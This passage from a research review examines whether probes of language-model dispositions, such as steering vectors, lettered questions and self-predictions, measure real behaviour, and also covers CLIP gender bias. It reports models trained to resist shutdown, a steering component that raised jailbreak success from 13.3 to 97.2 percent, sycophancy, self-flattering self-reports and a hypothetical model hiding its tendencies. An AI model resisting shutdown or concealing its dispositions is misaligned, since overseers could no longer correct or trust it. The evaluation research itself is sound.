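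Every behaviour increases at least slightly in both formats when the vector is added rather than subtracted. But the sizes of the two increases are almost unrelated across the seven behaviours, with a rank correlation of about −0.07. Refusal is the clearest false alarm, since its letter probability more than doubles while the free answers barely change. The preference for immediate reward shows the opposite error, since adding the vector leaves the letter probability almost unchanged but more than doubles the rating of the free answers.

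Some of this mismatch is to be expected, because the vectors came from answer letters and may partly encode how to answer lettered questions. The ratings also have limits, and seven behaviours is a small sample.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the lettered answers. For shutdown, training on the accepting answers raised the probability of accepting on new questions from 0.34 to 0.82, and the text rating from 4.75 to 8.86. Training on the resisting answers barely changed the probability, which was 0.35, but lowered the text rating to 0.00. This could mean that the probe missed a model that had learned to resist shutdown, or that training on single letters damaged the model's ability to write proper answers. An average of exactly zero over 50 answers is suspicious, and adding the steering vector did not raise it at all.

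Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that multiple-choice tests make steering look more successful than it is. They told Llama 2 7B never to let its user change it, added a steering vector for corrigibility, and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when it had lettered options to choose from, but when it had none, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

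This is a single example. When Panickssery and colleagues asked the same model the same open question, with a vector of the same strength but without the hostile instruction, the model did authorise the change. So the failure probably depends on the instruction, or on chance in sampling, as well as on the format.

Another example from Pres and colleagues supports using probabilities. They steered the model towards short-term rewards and had it complete a sentence about whether to take a car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but its next-token probabilities were 0.39 for "latter" and 0.39 for "immediate", so it could easily have chosen the other way in another sample. Someone who read only that reply would have missed a change that was visible in the probabilities. Pres and colleagues measured these probabilities at a point where the model was already writing its answer,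 a use that Hu and Levy's experiments also support.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built vectors from free replies instead of answer letters. For each of ten values, they took the average activations of replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average activations of replies that did not. The "intrinsic" vectors came from ordinary replies, and the "prompted" vectors came from replies to instructions to prioritise the value. They also tested what was left of each vector after removing its overlap with the other. The table shows how far each vector raised the target value in Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

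| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector moved the questionnaire by 44 percent of its range and the free text by 10 percent. Han and colleagues chose the steering layer by its effect on the questionnaire, which favours that format. The last two rows are harder to explain by the choice of layer. The prompted remainder looks more than three times as strong as the intrinsic one on the questionnaire, but the two are nearly equal in free text, and in English the intrinsic one is stronger (0.57 against 0.52).

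A likely reason is that the prompted vectors share a component that makes the model more obedient in general. On one test, steering along this component raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B's safety training from 13.3 to 97.2 percent. Such a component may strongly affect questionnaire answers because filling in a questionnaire requires following instructions. So even when a probe's results change after a real intervention, they can be misleading about which of two interventions changed the model's values more.

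### CLIP and its training pictures

If CLIP's training data are public, researchers can find out where an association came from without installing it themselves. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used programs to find almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures and label their perceived gender and race. For a word such as "sailor", they took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and computed the share that showed women.

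They compared this share with an association score from CLIP models trained on the same collection. The score has the same form as Ghate and colleagues' but measures how much closer a word is to pictures of women than to pictures of men. Over 2,261 words, mostly social roles and occupations, the correlation between the share and the score was 0.84 when the test pictures came from LAION, and 0.75 and 0.80 when they came from two other picture sets. The imbalance in the data accounts for 57 to 71 percent of the variation in the score.

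This is good evidence that CLIP's scores for gender and social roles reflect something the model learned, not just quirks of the test pictures. The evidence is weaker for the labels in the best-known probes. The correlation was lower for 356 words from Hamidieh and colleagues' list. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this is probably because adjectives often appear in captions that have nothing to do with people. For race, the comparison was inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with pictures of people who were not white.

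Their crime figures are only counts of captions. Men appeared with crime words 57 percent more often than their share of the pictures would predict, Black people 51 percent more often and Middle Eastern people 206 percent more often, while white people appeared 22 percent less often. These counts agree with Birhane and colleagues' finding that LAION-trained models called Black and Latino faces "criminal" more often than white ones, but do not show how closely the scores for individual crime words follow the data.

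The correlation for social roles also gives an idea of how far to trust a small score. Suppose scores and imbalances follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation *r* of 0.8, and measure both from their averages. The probability that a score of *s* standard deviations points in the same direction as the data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.33\,s)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a score of 1.25, the probability is 95 percent. For 0.25, it is 63 percent, not much better than a coin toss. An impressive correlation over thousands of words is compatible with frequent errors about words that are only slightly skewed.

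Girrbach and colleagues observed the imbalances in the training pictures but did not change them. Training one CLIP model on the original pictures and another on a rebalanced set would be a true test on models whose disposition is known.

### Back to ordinary models

Small differences are also the main difficulty with language models. Training on wrong trivia raised the choice of harmful options from 0 to 92 percent, whereas two commercial models might differ by only 5 points on a shutdown question. Suppose copies of one model, each trained on different irrelevant material, give "accept" probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two copies then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. A difference of 0.50 would be unmistakable, but a difference of at least 0.05 would appear in almost half of pairs without any change in disposition.

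Installed tendencies are usually strong and narrow, and a single word such as "risky" can often describe them. A more demanding test installs tendencies of different strengths. Plunkett and colleagues came close to this. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to weigh the attributes of a choice by randomly generated amounts, and the models could report these weights accurately. But the training gave the models a clean numerical rule, which an ordinary model may not have.

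In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models without first installing a disposition in them. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy and misuse of tools, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour under different conditions. One evaluation recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each exam subject. The models then predicted their own rates from a description of the situation. The average correlation with the measured rates was 0.04. A forced choice between two situations did better, at 0.22.

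Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation between its predicted and actual rates to 0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions, gave a correlation of 0.28, and using other models' answers about themselves to predict the model's behaviour gave 0.35. The answers seem to reflect a general picture of AI assistants, which models adjust to be more flattering when the question is about themselves. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower than that of a generic agent.

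These correlations concern which situations bring out a behaviour in one model, not whether one model is more sycophantic than another. The measured rates were also hard to predict. Even the model's observed behaviour in newly written scenarios correlated with them at only 0.14. Still, the contrast with the trained models is large, which suggests that success in detecting "risk-seeking" after fine-tuning provides little evidence about self-descriptions that nobody trained into the model.

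Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded rates, but the training changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they behaved before it. Anyone who installs a disposition therefore has to measure the behaviour again afterwards.

### Missing controls

The existing checks for false alarms, each from a different study, cover untreated models, a mismatched tendency and the wish to make a good impression. Asking the same question about AI agents in general is the easiest check to add to other probes. If a model gives "accept" the same probability whether the shutdown question is about itself or a typical AI assistant, the score may reflect a belief about assistants rather than a disposition of this model.

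Vaugrante and colleagues did not train any copy on correct trivia alone, so some of the change in their models could in principle come from fine-tuning itself. Such a control would need the same amount of training as the harmful copy, and training several controls would show how much scores vary when the disposition stays the same.

A second control would test whether a probe measures how a model behaves or only how it describes itself. The researcher trains one copy to describe itself as resisting shutdown while it continues to comply, and another to resist while it describes itself as compliant. A probe that measures behaviour should flag only the second copy. The steering results for refusal suggest that a lettered question could easily misclassify these copies. The second copy matters most for safety, since a model that conceals its tendencies would look just like it.
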